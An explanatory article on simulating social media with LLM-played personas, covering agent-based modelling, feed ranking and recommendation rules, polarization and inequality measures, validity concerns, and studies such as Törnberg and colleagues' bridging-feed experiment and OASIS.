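# Simulating social media with AI personas: what it shows about feed ranking and recommendation

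## Simulating a social platform: the basic ideas

A generative social simulation of social media is an artificial platform whose users are all played by a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text in response to a written prompt. Each user acts from a description (for example, a 38-year-old Democrat in Ohio who follows baseball), sees other users' posts, and can like, share, comment or follow. A researcher can change the rule that orders the posts, rerun the simulation with the same users, and compare the two runs. Researchers usually hope to learn something about real platforms, such as whether a different feed would make people less hostile to one another. How well a simulation can support such conclusions depends partly on questions that predate language models.

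### Agent-based models

The method is a form of agent-based modelling, in which many simulated actors follow behavioural rules and group patterns arise from their interaction. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, explain the idea with a flock of starlings. No bird leads the flock, and each one responds to its neighbours. Programmers in the 1980s found that if they modelled the individual birds, the swirling flock appeared by itself. In social science, the approach goes back to Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation in the early 1970s. Epstein (2006), in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, describes the standard experiment, which is to place a varied population of agents in some space or network, let them interact by simple local rules without central control, and see whether the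 large-scale pattern emerges.

In a well-known example, each agent holds an opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, it replaces that opinion with the average of all opinions within a fixed distance of it, including its own. Modellers call this bounded confidence because agents are influenced only by those with similar opinions. Krause and Hegselmann and, independently, Deffuant and colleagues presented models of this kind in 2000, according to the survey *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007).

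Suppose five agents start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. If the distance is 0.25, the first three hear only one another and move to 0.2, the other two move to 0.75, and all five stay there. If the distance is 0.45, the agents at 0.3 and 0.7 can hear each other. Their neighbours move with them, and after three rounds all five agents are at 0.41. *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (Noorazar, Vixie and colleagues, 2019) reports that large populations switch from lasting camps to consensus at a distance of about 0.19, or about 0.27 in Deffuant's version, where agents meet two at a time. The distance, which could be read as open-mindedness, can therefore decide whether a population divides, even though no agent has division as a goal.

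Much of such a model's appeal is that anyone can follow it from start to finish, but it leaves out nearly everything that happens when one person reads another's post. The message is a number, without wording or tone, so no reader can take it the wrong way. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, ran a small test of how much tone matters when the readers are LLMs. Their simulated readers were mildly to fairly strongly opposed to remote work (at -0.2, -0.4 or -0.6 on a scale from -1 to +1) and received a post in favour of it from a friend at +0.6. One version made the case calmly, and the other added a sentence dismissing anyone who disagreed. A numerical model treats the two posts as the same message. The LLM readers moved 0.23 towards the sender on average after the calm post and 0.06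 after the rude one, and the share that moved towards the sender at all fell from 53% to 27%. This finding is about a language model's response to rudeness; people may respond more or less strongly.

### LLM agents, personas and feeds

In a generative social simulation, an LLM replaces the hand-written rule. Each simulated user is an LLM agent with a persona, a text description of the user the model should act as. In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023) built personas from the American National Election Study, a large survey of political attitudes, by turning answers into sentences such as "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020". When an agent's turn comes, the program prompts the LLM with the persona and some posts to generate what this user would do. The program then adds the reply to the platform as a like, a comment or a new post, which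 changes what later agents see. Ordinary code handles the rest, including who acts when and which posts reach whom.

The posts come from the agent's feed, the ordered list a user sees at one time. A ranking policy decides the order. Suppose one Republican's post has ten likes, all from Republicans, and another Republican's post has six, four of them from Democrats. A policy that counts all likes ranks the first post higher. Bridging ranking, which favours posts likely to be valued across a social or political divide, can reverse the order. The version Törnberg and colleagues built counts only likes from the party opposed to the author's, so it ranks the second post higher, with four likes to the first post's zero.

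A recommendation policy decides which posts, items or accounts from outside a user's own connections the user sees. It can suggest a new connection, which changes who hears from whom from then on, or show a single post to extra users, which leaves the network unchanged. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues separate the two in their experiments. The distinction is easy to miss because people tend to call both "the algorithm" on commercial platforms.

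### Why simulate at all

Real platforms are becoming harder for outsiders to study because major platforms have restricted the channels through which researchers used to collect posts. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) raise this difficulty in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, a simulation study of six proposed reforms. Even complete records would show only how people behaved under the feeds they had, and many of the interesting proposals are for feeds that nobody has built. Live experiments can test new feeds, but they generally need the company's cooperation and carry risks for users. For example, testing whether a feed makes people angrier risks making some users angrier.

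Better access would not solve another problem with field experiments, which randomly change what real people see in ordinary use of a platform. These experiments usually change the feeds of selected users and leave everyone else's alone. Suppose 1,000 users out of a million get a feed that pushes insults down the page. Those users see fewer insults, but the people who write the posts still have 999,000 readers under the old rule, so they have little reason to write differently, and the selected users' friends keep quarrelling as before. If everyone got the new feed, people who post might notice that insults no longer won attention and change their tone, or find some other way to provoke. An experiment on selected users therefore measures how a new feed affects a reader on an otherwise unchanged platform. Törnberg and colleagues give this limitation as one of their main reasons for using simulation.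 In a simulation, every agent can get the new feed at once, and their reactions can build on one another.

Still, they said they wanted only to map a range of possible outcomes that could guide later research, not to recreate real conversations.

### The measures

Most studies of this kind report their results in a handful of numbers.

The E–I index ("external minus internal") measures how far ties stay within groups. It equals the cross-group ties minus the within-group ties, divided by all ties, and runs from -1 (only within groups) to +1 (only across them). If a user follows ten accounts, eight from the same party and two from the other, the index is (2 - 8) / 10 = -0.6. The share of ties that cross groups is the index plus 1, divided by 2. The simulated follower networks in *Can We Fix Social Media?* had an average index of -0.84, which means that 8% of ties crossed party lines. The right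 point of comparison depends on the sizes of the groups. In a population that is 70% one party and 30% the other, people who followed accounts at random would produce an index of about -0.16, not 0.

Researchers measure inequality of attention with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when all users are equal towards 1 when one user has everything. One way to compute it for followers is to add up the differences in follower count between every pair of users, then divide by the number of users times the total number of followers. If four users have 1, 1, 1 and 5 followers, three of the six pairs differ by 4 and the others don't differ, so the coefficient is 12 / (4 × 8) = 0.375. If the last user had all eight followers, it would be 0.75, the highest possible value for four users. In the same simulated networks, Larooij and Törnberg found coefficients of 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts,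 with a tenth of the posts receiving 90% of all reposts.

Researchers usually measure opinion spread by variance, the average squared distance from the mean opinion. On a scale from -1 to +1, four agents at -0.5, -0.5, +0.5 and +0.5 have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25. If each moved to the nearer end of the scale, the variance would rise to 1. If all four moved to +1, it would fall to 0, even though every opinion would be extreme. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues therefore also track the average distance from the neutral midpoint. Neither measure includes affective polarization, the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other. Someone who rates their own party at 80 degrees out of 100 and the other at 30 has a gap of 50, which can widen even if their policy opinions don't change.

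Hostility is the hardest of these to measure. Törnberg and colleagues define toxic conversation as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and they estimate it with Perspective API, which automatically scores a text between 0 and 1. Researchers then average the scores over posts. Three posts with scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20 average 0.09, mostly because of the third, so a small change in the average can come from a few very toxic posts or from a slight increase across all of them. The score is also a machine's estimate of how a reader would react to the text. Törnberg and colleagues used it as an interim measure and planned to add human raters later.

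### Four questions about validity

Whether a simulation is "realistic" is too vague a question to answer, and the evidence that bears on it comes in several unrelated kinds.

It is hard to check whether a single agent acts like the person its persona describes, because a proper test needs the real person's behaviour in the same situation. But there are reasons to doubt it. In their review of the field, Larooij and Törnberg report that LLMs tend to write longer and more polite text than people do, and that when a prompt describes a member of some social group, the model often produces an exaggerated stereotype.

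Agents can reproduce real group patterns without behaving like real individuals, and the reverse. If half the agents are too angry and half too mild, for example, their average hostility may still match the real average. Agents may also reproduce a pattern because the LLM has read about it. Published research on echo chambers and unequal follower counts is very likely in LLMs' training data, so a pattern that seems to arise from the agents' interaction may be a repetition of the literature. This problem, which Larooij and Törnberg call data leakage, is most worrying when a study's only evidence of realism is that it reproduced a familiar finding.

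Anyone who wants to redesign a feed also needs to know whether a policy change affects the agents as it would affect people. A simulation could match a platform as it stands today and still respond wrongly to a change. Researchers often run checks that have little to do with this. Of the 35 studies in the review, 15 relied solely on subjective judgements of whether the output seemed plausible, sometimes made by an LLM. Larooij and Törnberg argue that showing that posts read like human posts does little to validate a simulation of feed algorithms. They would rather see evidence about sharing, how users respond to what they see, or how they form ties.

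Robustness means that a result survives reasonable changes in how the simulation is built or worded. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) treat it as a separate requirement from realism and show how a lack of it can go unnoticed. Several runs of a simulation may all end in ideologically sorted communities while a large share of the agents land in different communities each time, so the overall pattern looks stable even though the process behind it is not. They propose modest checks for a study that only suggests a hypothesis, stronger ones for a study that explains why a pattern arises, and the strongest for policy advice. That seems right, but it costs money. At June 2025 prices, Larooij and Törnberg estimated that a small simulation of 100 agents would cost about $5 a run with the cheapest OpenAI model,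 and that a modest sweep over two settings, with repeats, would cost $5,000. Most of the studies they reviewed relied on a single run. Even a result that survives every change of wording and model can still be wrong about people.

### Possible causes and actual causes

A simulated network can come to look like a real one, split by party and dominated by a few accounts, without showing what causes the split on real platforms. Epstein (2005), an advocate of agent-based modeling, explains why in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*. His motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it", but he rejects the converse, that growing a pattern is enough to explain it. A model might reproduce the settlement pattern of the ancient Anasazi, a people of the American Southwest, with agents who stumble around backwards and blindfolded, and nobody would accept that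 as an account of how the Anasazi lived. A model that generates a pattern is only a candidate explanation. Several mechanisms may generate the same pattern equally well, and choosing among them requires evidence about how individuals behave, perhaps from a psychology laboratory.

In Schelling's segregation model, neighbourhoods divide because of the preferences of individual households. Larooij and Törnberg object that the model leaves out structural racism and redlining (the refusal of loans in Black neighbourhoods), and so makes segregation look like something that no collective action could have prevented. The model does show that individual preferences can be enough to divide neighbourhoods, but it cannot show that they caused the segregation of any particular city.

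Knowing a possible cause is still useful, mainly for challenging claims that some other cause is necessary. If partisan camps form on a simulated platform with no recommendation policy, it is harder to argue that camps need one, provided the agents choose whom to follow roughly as people do.

The reason camps form matters a great deal for questions about ranking. Users might read each other's profiles and pick their own side, or the feed might mostly show them their own side. Either mechanism could produce an E–I index of -0.84, but a new ranking policy would change little in the first case and might break up the camps in the second. Two simulations could therefore produce very similar results for the current platform but lead to opposite advice about how to reform it, and rerunning either one would not show which is right.

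## How the agents and their feeds are built

A simulated platform runs as a loop, in which each agent's likes, comments and follows affect what the next agents see. Researchers make choices at every step, and some of these choices can affect the result of a ranking experiment even before anyone changes the ranking rule.

### From a survey answer to a persona

The American National Election Study asks people how warmly they feel towards each party. Törnberg and colleagues subtract one rating from the other and scale the difference to a partisanship score between -1 and +1. For example, someone who rates the Democrats at 85 degrees and the Republicans at 15 has a difference of 70 degrees, which puts them 0.7 of the way to the Democratic end. The program turns a strongly one-sided score into a sentence such as "You are a strong Democrat", while a respondent without a preference gets "You prefer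 neither party." The ratings work better here than asking people which party they belong to, since many who call themselves independents clearly favour one side.

Other answers become sentences in the same way, but only if they are informative about the person. The program skips politicians whom the respondent feels neither warm nor cold towards. Someone who often discusses politics gets the line "You like to argue about politics", and someone who never does gets hobbies such as fishing instead. The researchers then ask the LLM to add a name and plausible extras, such as a favourite sports team or specific political opinions. These additions are the model's guess about what kind of person gives these answers, so they can reflect its stereotypes. The survey-based sentences also affect how the agents behave. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, a 2026 study of persona construction, found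 that agents became less polarized when their personas no longer included partisan statements.

Survey answers also control settings that never appear in the prompt, including how often an agent is active, which news outlets' stories it can share, and whom it is likely to follow. Each agent follows 30 others, and the chance that one agent follows another falls as the gap between their partisanship scores grows. Because the researchers built this partisan division into the follower network, the effect of a ranking rule can be measured only from likes and comments.

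### One user's turn

In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) built a network of 20,000 agents to test messages that encourage people to vote, and they print one agent's session in full. User 16 is a 28-year-old Black man with a bachelor's degree who works very long hours in a craft and repair job. These details come from US Census data, which contain nothing about politics, so a second LLM used them to assign him the political stance "Slight center-left, rarely votes". An LLM also chose his interests and four close friends.

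In round 19, 11 days before the election, the program builds a feed for User 16. It starts with posts that the agent has not seen or that have new replies. From these it picks up to five, mixing posts that match the agent's interests, posts from accounts the agent follows, popular posts and a few others for variety. It puts posts by followed accounts first, then posts that those accounts have liked or replied to, then the rest by total engagement.

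The prompt opens with the persona and a short history, which the program has to include because an LLM keeps nothing from one call to the next. User 16 was last active in round 13, liked two posts, and rated his likelihood of voting at 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The five posts come next. The first is a general appeal for progress and equality, with notes that its author works in local government, that User 16 doesn't follow this person, and that one account he follows has liked the post. The LLM must choose a reaction to each post, decide whether to follow or unfollow its author, give a new likelihood of voting, and say when User 16 will next log in.

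In the reply, User 16 likes the first two posts and ignores the other three. He follows nobody new, stays at 2, and plans to return in three rounds. The program records the likes and adds a random amount to the return time. When one of User 16's followers next receives the first post, it will show one more like from an account they follow, and the ranking rule favours posts with such likes. If User 16 had followed the author, that author's later posts would have gone to the top group in his own feed. Many thousands of small updates like these make up a run. (On election day, User 16 does not vote.)

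The prompt also includes an instruction to strongly prefer likes to replies and a statement that posts higher in the feed are more likely to get a reaction. This can make the activity look more natural, but it also builds in an effect that researchers studying ranking would want to measure. If agents respond most to the top posts, they may simply be following the prompt. This matters little for Shirani and Bayati's own experiment, which compares voting messages under a single ranking rule.

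Törnberg and colleagues also steer their agents through the comment prompt. They ask the agent to pick exactly one thread that it would react to emotionally, whether from agreement or disagreement, and they allow sarcasm, swearing, lies and personal attacks. Without such permission, the usual politeness of LLMs might make the conversations unrealistically mild. But the amount of hostility then depends partly on how much the prompt invites. They based the length of comments on data instead, by fitting a distribution to 300,000 real tweets, with a median of about 11 words, and drawing each comment's target length from it.

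### The same three posts under different rules

Suppose a platform has three posts:

| Post | Author | Democratic likes | Republican likes | Comments | Likes plus comments | Likes from the opposite party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Democrat | 39 | 1 | 20 | 60 | 1 |
| B | Republican | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| C | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by engagement, which adds up likes and comments, gives the order A, B, C. Ranking by likes from the opposite party gives B, A, C. A chronological feed puts C first because it is the newest.

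The order of posts affects later engagement. If agents see only the top post, an engagement ranking shows all of them A. Some will comment, and A's lead will grow even if every comment is an insult, because the rule counts comments regardless of content. Comments do not affect the ranking under the opposite-party rule, but that rule does not require balanced support. If A spread widely enough to collect 4,000 Democratic likes and 9 Republican ones, it would overtake B.

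Under either of the first two rules, Post C cannot rise until somebody likes it, which requires somebody to see it first. A simulation therefore needs some way to show users new posts, such as the places for variety in User 16's feed. A chronological feed puts every new post at the top, but only until someone else posts.

A feed also depends on which posts the ranking rule is applied to. On one platform that Törnberg and colleagues built, agents see posts only from accounts they follow. A Republican agent who follows no Democrats there would never see post A, however many likes it had.

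### Memory, reflection and planning

User 16's memory is a few lines about his last visit. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a much fuller design, used for 25 agents in Smallville, a small town that resembles the video game The Sims. Builders of social media simulators have drawn on this design, although Smallville is not a social network.

Each agent starts with a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, runs a pharmacy and lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and his son Eddy, who studies music. The program splits this description into statements, which become John's first memories. It then records whatever he does or notices in the memory stream, a dated list in plain English. The list soon becomes too long to fit in a prompt, and summarizing all of it produces bland answers, so the program has to select the memories that matter at the moment.

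The program chooses which memories to put in the prompt by giving each one three scores, rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, and adding them up. Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory, so before rescaling, a memory keeps 89% of its recency after a day and 43% after a week. The LLM rates importance from 1 to 10, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. Suppose someone asks an agent about a chemistry test. This morning's breakfast might score 1.0 for recency, 0 for importance and 0.1 for relevance, a total of 1.1. A talk with the chemistry teacher two days ago might score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, a total of 1.9, and would go into the prompt first.

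Single memories are often not enough for an agent to draw a sensible conclusion. Park and colleagues asked Klaus, an agent playing a student, whom he would like to spend an hour with. With only raw observations, he chose Wolfgang, the neighbour he met most often, though the two only ever passed each other. They address this problem with reflection. When the total importance of recent events passes a threshold, which happened two or three times a day, the LLM reads the latest 100 memories, generates questions about them, and records general conclusions along with the memories that support them. One conclusion was that Klaus is dedicated to his research. With reflections, he chose Maria, who also does research.

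Planning keeps agents from repeating themselves. If the program only prompts the LLM for what Klaus would do now, he has lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1. Agents therefore start each day with a rough plan, which the LLM breaks down into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. They can change the plan when something happens. The program also stores plans and reflections in the memory stream so it can retrieve them later.

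The researchers ran the town for two days of game time. At the start, only one agent knew that Sam was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew about the Valentine's Day party she was planning. By the end, 8 agents knew about Sam and 13 about the party. The number of pairs who knew of each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300. Of the 12 agents besides Isabella who knew about the party, 5 came. Three of the absentees said they had other commitments, and the other four said they were interested but had never planned to go.

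To test individual agents, Park and colleagues asked 100 people to watch a replay of one agent's life and then rank five sets of interview answers by how believable they were. Four sets came from versions of the agent, and the fifth came from a paid online worker who had watched the same replay and answered in character. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings similar to chess ratings. The full agent scored 29.9, the version without reflection 26.9, and the version without reflection or planning 25.6. The workers scored 23.0, and the version without memory, reflection or planning scored 21.2. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the workers and the lowest-scoring version.

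Removing one component at a time, a test called ablation, shows that memory, planning and reflection each made an agent's answers more believable. It doesn't show that news of the party would have spread differently without them, because every version answered from memories that the full agent had built up. Park and colleagues chose not to rerun the town for each version, since the runs would have diverged and become hard to compare.

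Believability is also a weaker test than accuracy. The judges could say whether an answer suited John Lin, but he is fictional, so they could not check it against his own answer. When an agent is based on an interview with a real person, researchers can at least compare its answers with that person's. The judges also found text by the human role-players less believable than text by the full agent, so a high score does not mean that an agent behaves as a person would.

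Some of the errors in Smallville would matter a great deal in a study of opinions. The agents were overly polite and cooperative, probably because of how the underlying model was trained. Isabella received many suggestions for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a networking event, and rarely refused any. In time she took on other agents' interests and said she was very interested in literature. On a simulated social network, researchers could easily mistake this kind of change for persuasion.

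### OASIS and its million agents

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that can run up to a million agents on an imitation of X or Reddit. Its environment server is a database of users, posts, comments, follows and past actions, much like the one behind a real platform. A recommendation system reads this database and stores a set of posts for each user. The agent module records what each agent has seen and done, and offers it up to 21 actions, including following, muting, searching and doing nothing. A time engine activates agents using a separate probability for each hour of an agent's day.

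The feed modelled on X combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts from other accounts. Posts from followed accounts are ranked by likes. Other posts get a score that multiplies three numbers, which measure how closely the post matches the user's profile and recent posts, how new it is, and how many followers its author has. The last number is 1 for authors with up to about a thousand followers and 2 for an author with a million, so the more popular author's post scores twice as high if the two posts are equally new and match the user equally well.

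The feed modelled on Reddit trades votes against time. Ignoring posts with more dislikes than likes, the score is

log₁₀(likes − dislikes) + (time of posting in seconds) / 45,000.

Having ten times as many net likes therefore has the same effect on a post's rank as being 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours, newer. In the earlier example, post B has 12 likes to post A's 40, so it would overtake A if it were more than about six and a half hours newer. Post C would be last however new it was, because the full formula adds nothing for recency when a post's likes and dislikes are equal.

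To make large runs possible, the agents use a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on the researchers' own hardware, and the program spreads simultaneous requests across the processors. The largest run combined 196 agents modelled on real users with large followings and a million ordinary agents whose profiles an LLM had written. It followed four true news stories and four false versions for 60 steps, took up to a week on 24 graphics processors, and produced more posts related to the false versions than to the true ones. But each ordinary agent had only a 1% chance of being active in each step, so about 55% of them would never have acted. The million is therefore better understood as the size of the potential audience than as the number of participants.

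Yang and colleagues also compared smaller runs with human data. For information spread, they took 198 real Twitter posts, each with a record of who reposted it and from whom, and gave the agents the real users' profiles, follows and earlier posts. They compared the first 150 minutes of simulated and real spread. At a typical moment, the simulation was off by about 30% of the final real value. On average, it came close on the number of users involved and on the largest number of users at any one step from the post's author, but its chains of reposts were too short. They suspect that their simplified recommendation system and user profiles failed to capture the ordinary users who pass a post from one circle to another.

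A 30% error is respectable for such a complicated process, but the test was easier because the researchers drew the users from the records of who had reposted each post. It therefore cannot show whether the agents would distinguish people who share a post from the much larger number who see it and don't share it, and a feed experiment depends heavily on that distinction.

The recommendation system was essential to the result. When the researchers removed it, most posts stopped spreading early, usually after one very popular account had broadcast them to its followers. Some entertainment posts still did well because fans already followed one another closely. The simulation also matched the real data less well when every agent was active at every step.

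The herding test followed a human experiment that Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published in 2013. Yang and colleagues started some Reddit comments with one like, others with one dislike, and the rest with neither. After an initial like, the agents' final scores were close to the human ones. After an initial dislike, the agents tended to add dislikes or hold back likes, whereas people had tended to correct the score upwards. The comparison is loose because the agents judged comments from 2023, while the human scores came from the older experiment. Still, the difference is a concern for testing ranking rules that use dislikes, because these agents could vote down a post that people would have voted back up.

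In a second herding experiment, agents read false statements, such as a claim that Shanghai is a twin city of Atlanta. Yang and colleagues saw no herding with 100 agents, but with 10,000, posts that started with a dislike drew clearly more disagreement in the comments than other posts did. They conclude that herding is stronger in larger groups. However, the small run produced only about 14 new comments per step, compared with nearly 1,400 in the large run, so noise may have hidden the effect in the small group.

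### Where designs differ

Simulations that look alike in outline can differ in at least six ways that affect what they are able to find.

Agents' memory ranges from none to a full record. The agents of Törnberg and colleagues have no working memory of earlier turns, so they can't hold a grudge or get tired of a topic, but this is reasonable for a simulation of a single day. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) adapts OASIS for networks of 20 to 40 agents and gives each agent a recap of its recent activity, the accounts it interacts with most, and the replies it has received since its last turn.

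The actions available to agents limit which problems can arise on the platform. Agents in the study by Larooij and Törnberg can post, repost and follow, but they can't comment, so they can't quarrel under a post. Törnberg and colleagues' agents can quarrel, but they can't repost or gain followers. Agents' activity also depends on whether they may ignore what they see. According to the OASIS prompt, users mostly just look at a post without reacting, whereas an agent that must choose a thread to comment on can't read without commenting.

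The follower network can be fixed or change during the run. If it is fixed, a new ranking rule may change who likes whose posts, but it can't break up an echo chamber in the network. Larooij and Törnberg let the network grow as agents discover one another, so the feed can influence who follows whom, which then influences the feed. Shirani and Bayati start with real Twitter connections and let agents revise them.

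Feeds are short, with five posts in Shirani and Bayati's simulation and ten in Larooij and Törnberg's. Five of those ten come from followed accounts, and the other five are popular posts from other accounts. When Larooij and Törnberg test a new ranking rule, it changes only the second five. An LLM receives the whole feed in one prompt, whereas a person may stop scrolling after three posts. Ranking in these simulations may therefore mainly affect which posts get into the feed, and their order may matter less than it does for people.

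The posts can be real or generated. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a study of news engagement built on OASIS, showed its agents real posts from X. Real posts keep the tone of human writing, but their authors can't respond to a new ranking rule. Agents that write their own posts could in principle adapt to what gets attention, but they fill the feed with an LLM's style.

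Some researchers add randomness to the ranking. OASIS shows each agent a random selection from its stored recommendations. Roytburg and Ippolito rank posts by comments and recency, then add separate random noise for each agent so that the agents don't all see the same feed and concentrate on the same few posts. With noise of a standard size, a post with ten comments would rank above an equally old post with one comment about 73% of the time instead of always. Without noise, a post's small early lead can grow simply because every agent sees the same posts at the top, and a researcher might mistake the resulting inequality for a property of social media.

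## Simulated tests of feed ranking rules

The two best-known experiments on feed ranking in simulated social media seem to conflict, in large part because the researchers built and measured different things. In 2023, Törnberg and colleagues found that a bridging feed made simulated conversations less hostile and far less divided by party. In 2025, Larooij and Törnberg tried six reforms, including another kind of bridging feed, on a different simulated platform and found modest improvements at best. Journalists covered the second study widely, often as evidence that feed algorithms are not to blame for social media's problems.

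### One day on three feeds

Törnberg and colleagues based their 500 agents on people in the 2020 American National Election Study who said they used Twitter. The sample leans young and contains more Democrats than Republicans, but most of the agents don't associate with a party and never discuss politics online. The underlying model is GPT-3.5, and the simulation covers roughly one day, 1 July 2020. (The personas include votes from that November's election, a small anachronism.)

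The program first picks some agents to post. Each one receives 15 news stories from that day and shares the one that interests it most, with a comment. The big stories that day were the COVID pandemic, the Black Lives Matter protests and the cancellation of the minor league baseball season. The program then picks agents one at a time to read a feed, like any posts they endorse, and reply to one thread. By the end of the day, about 30% of the agents have liked and commented.

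The researchers ran the same 500 personas on three platforms, each with a different feed. The "following" feed showed the posts with the most likes and comments from accounts the persona followed. The "popular" feed used the same ranking but drew on everyone's posts. The "bridging" feed also drew on everyone's posts but ranked them by likes from the party opposed to the author's. The researchers predicted that the "following" feed would produce little contact between the parties and little hostility, the "popular" feed more of both, and the "bridging" feed contact without the hostility.

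| Feed | Posts from | Ranked by | Toxicity | E–I index, comments | E–I index, likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | Followed accounts | Likes plus comments | 0.09 | -0.89 | -0.97 |
| Popular | Everyone | Likes plus comments | 0.13 | -0.70 | -0.78 |
| Bridging | Everyone | Likes from the opposite party | 0.07 | 0.33 | -0.18 |

About 6% of comments crossed party lines on the following feed, 15% on the popular feed and 67% on the bridging feed. For likes, the figures were about 2%, 11% and 41%. The predictions held, and the bridging feed did better than expected because it was less toxic than even the following feed, where agents talked almost entirely to their own side.

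The researchers also read the conversations to see why. On the popular feed, agents replied to posts from the other side that upset them. Those replies counted as engagement and pushed the posts further up the feed, where they upset more agents. The bridging feed favoured subjects that cut across party lines, such as LGBTQ representation in country music, so some of the drop in toxicity may come from a change of subject. That would still be an effect of the ranking rule, but it is different from making people more civil when they argue about Donald Trump. To measure civility directly, a researcher could show agents the same post under each feed and compare the replies from agents on the other side from its author.

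Törnberg and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the popular feed's toxicity score of 0.13 is close to the average they measured for English-language tweets from the United States. But Twitter in 2020 relied heavily on posts from accounts that users followed, so the following feed, which scored 0.09, is arguably the better comparison. All three scores also depend on how much the comment prompt encourages hostility.

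### How much of the difference is due to bridging

The popular feed differs from the following feed only in which posts are eligible, and the bridging feed differs from the popular feed only in how the program ranks them. The bridging feed therefore differs from the following feed in both respects, so the drop in toxicity from 0.09 to 0.07 between them doesn't isolate the effect of bridging.

A fourth platform that applied bridging order only to posts from followed accounts would complete the design. Bridging might have little effect there, because an author's followers mostly share the author's politics and few opponents would see the post to like it. If so, adding bridging to an existing feed would work only if that feed also showed people posts from strangers.

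The comparison between the popular and bridging feeds is much cleaner, and the differences are larger. Toxicity falls by nearly half, and the cross-party share of comments rises by about 52 percentage points, compared with about 10 points from opening the feed to everyone's posts without changing the ranking.

The figures for likes are weaker evidence because the bridging feed uses cross-party likes to choose its posts. Suppose a Republican's post about baseball has eight likes from Democrats. The feed moves it up, more Democrats see it, and some of them like it too. The share of cross-party likes rises even though no agent has become more open to the other side. The increase shows that the rule finds posts with cross-party appeal, as intended, but an increase is likely whenever a feed selects posts for those likes.

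Comments don't enter the bridging score, so they make a better test, but their index could still rise because of the mix of authors. The rule counts likes from opponents without adjusting for how many opponents an author has, and the sample contains more Democrats than Republicans. Suppose 70 Democrats and 30 Republicans see every post, and a fifth of the author's opponents like it. A Republican's post scores 14 and a Democrat's scores 6, so Republican posts fill the top of the feed. If everyone comments on those posts regardless of party, 70% of comments cross party lines, for an index of 0.4. That is higher than the 0.33 in the table, even though no one in the example prefers to comment on the other party's posts. A breakdown by the author's party would show whether something like this happened. A rule based on the share of opponents who like a post would avoid the problem.

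The results table also gives a single number for each outcome, with no spread across repeated runs. Only about 150 agents liked and commented on each platform. Even if each platform had 150 independent comments, with toxicity scores that typically varied by 0.12 from one comment to the next, chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between two platforms. It could easily explain the gap of 0.02 between the following and bridging feeds, but would be very unlikely to produce the gap of 0.06 between the popular and bridging feeds. The comments aren't independent, however, because one angry thread that reaches the top early can shape everything after it. A whole run is therefore closer to a single observation than to 150. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that a repeat with the same model could give substantially different results, and that checking this would take many runs.

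The design also can't show how users would adapt if everyone got the new feed, which is one benefit of simulation. The agents write their original posts before anyone has reacted, and without memory they can't learn that insults have stopped getting attention. The feed affects their replies only by determining what they see. Real users form theories about what an algorithm rewards and write accordingly, which the researchers list among the things the model omits. On a real platform, a bridging feed might lead people to write better posts over time, or bland ones that offend nobody.

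I would not call the 2023 result weak, exactly.

The gap between the popular and bridging feeds is large, and its explanation is plausible. But the gap was measured over one short simulated day with one model, and the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

### A network that grows through reposts

Larooij and Törnberg's platform also has 500 agents with personas from the election study, this time played by GPT-4o mini, and its follower network grows during the run. Each run has 10,000 steps, about 20 per agent, and they ran the baseline five times.

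Reposts on this platform also affect who follows whom. Suppose Ana follows Ben, and Ben reposts something by Carla. Ana sees Carla's post and may follow her, in which case she will also see whatever Carla posts or reposts. If Ben mostly reposts people from his own party, those are mostly the people Ana discovers through him, and her own reposts do the same for her followers. Larooij and Törnberg see this loop as the main cause of the platform's problems. Partisan reactions determine which posts spread, those posts determine who gains followers, and the resulting network determines what people react to next.

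The baseline showed three problems that researchers have also described on real platforms. The follower network split by party, with an average E–I index of -0.84. Attention was very unequal, with Gini coefficients of 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. Stronger partisans also had more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so strength of partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts. Larooij and Törnberg call this effect modest.

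They then tested six reforms:

| Reform | What changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | Outside posts appear because they are new, not popular | Gini falls to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts, but the link between partisanship and influence grows stronger |
| Playing down dominant voices | Heavily reposted material loses visibility | Less reduction in inequality than under chronological order |
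| Boosting the other party | Agents see more posts from political opponents | Little effect |
| Bridging | Posts with signs of empathy and reasoning rise | E–I index moves to -0.74, but a few high-scoring posts take much of the attention |
| Hiding social statistics | Agents no longer see counts such as followers | Little structural change, with slightly more following and reposting |
| Hiding biographies | Agents no longer see profile descriptions | Little structural change |

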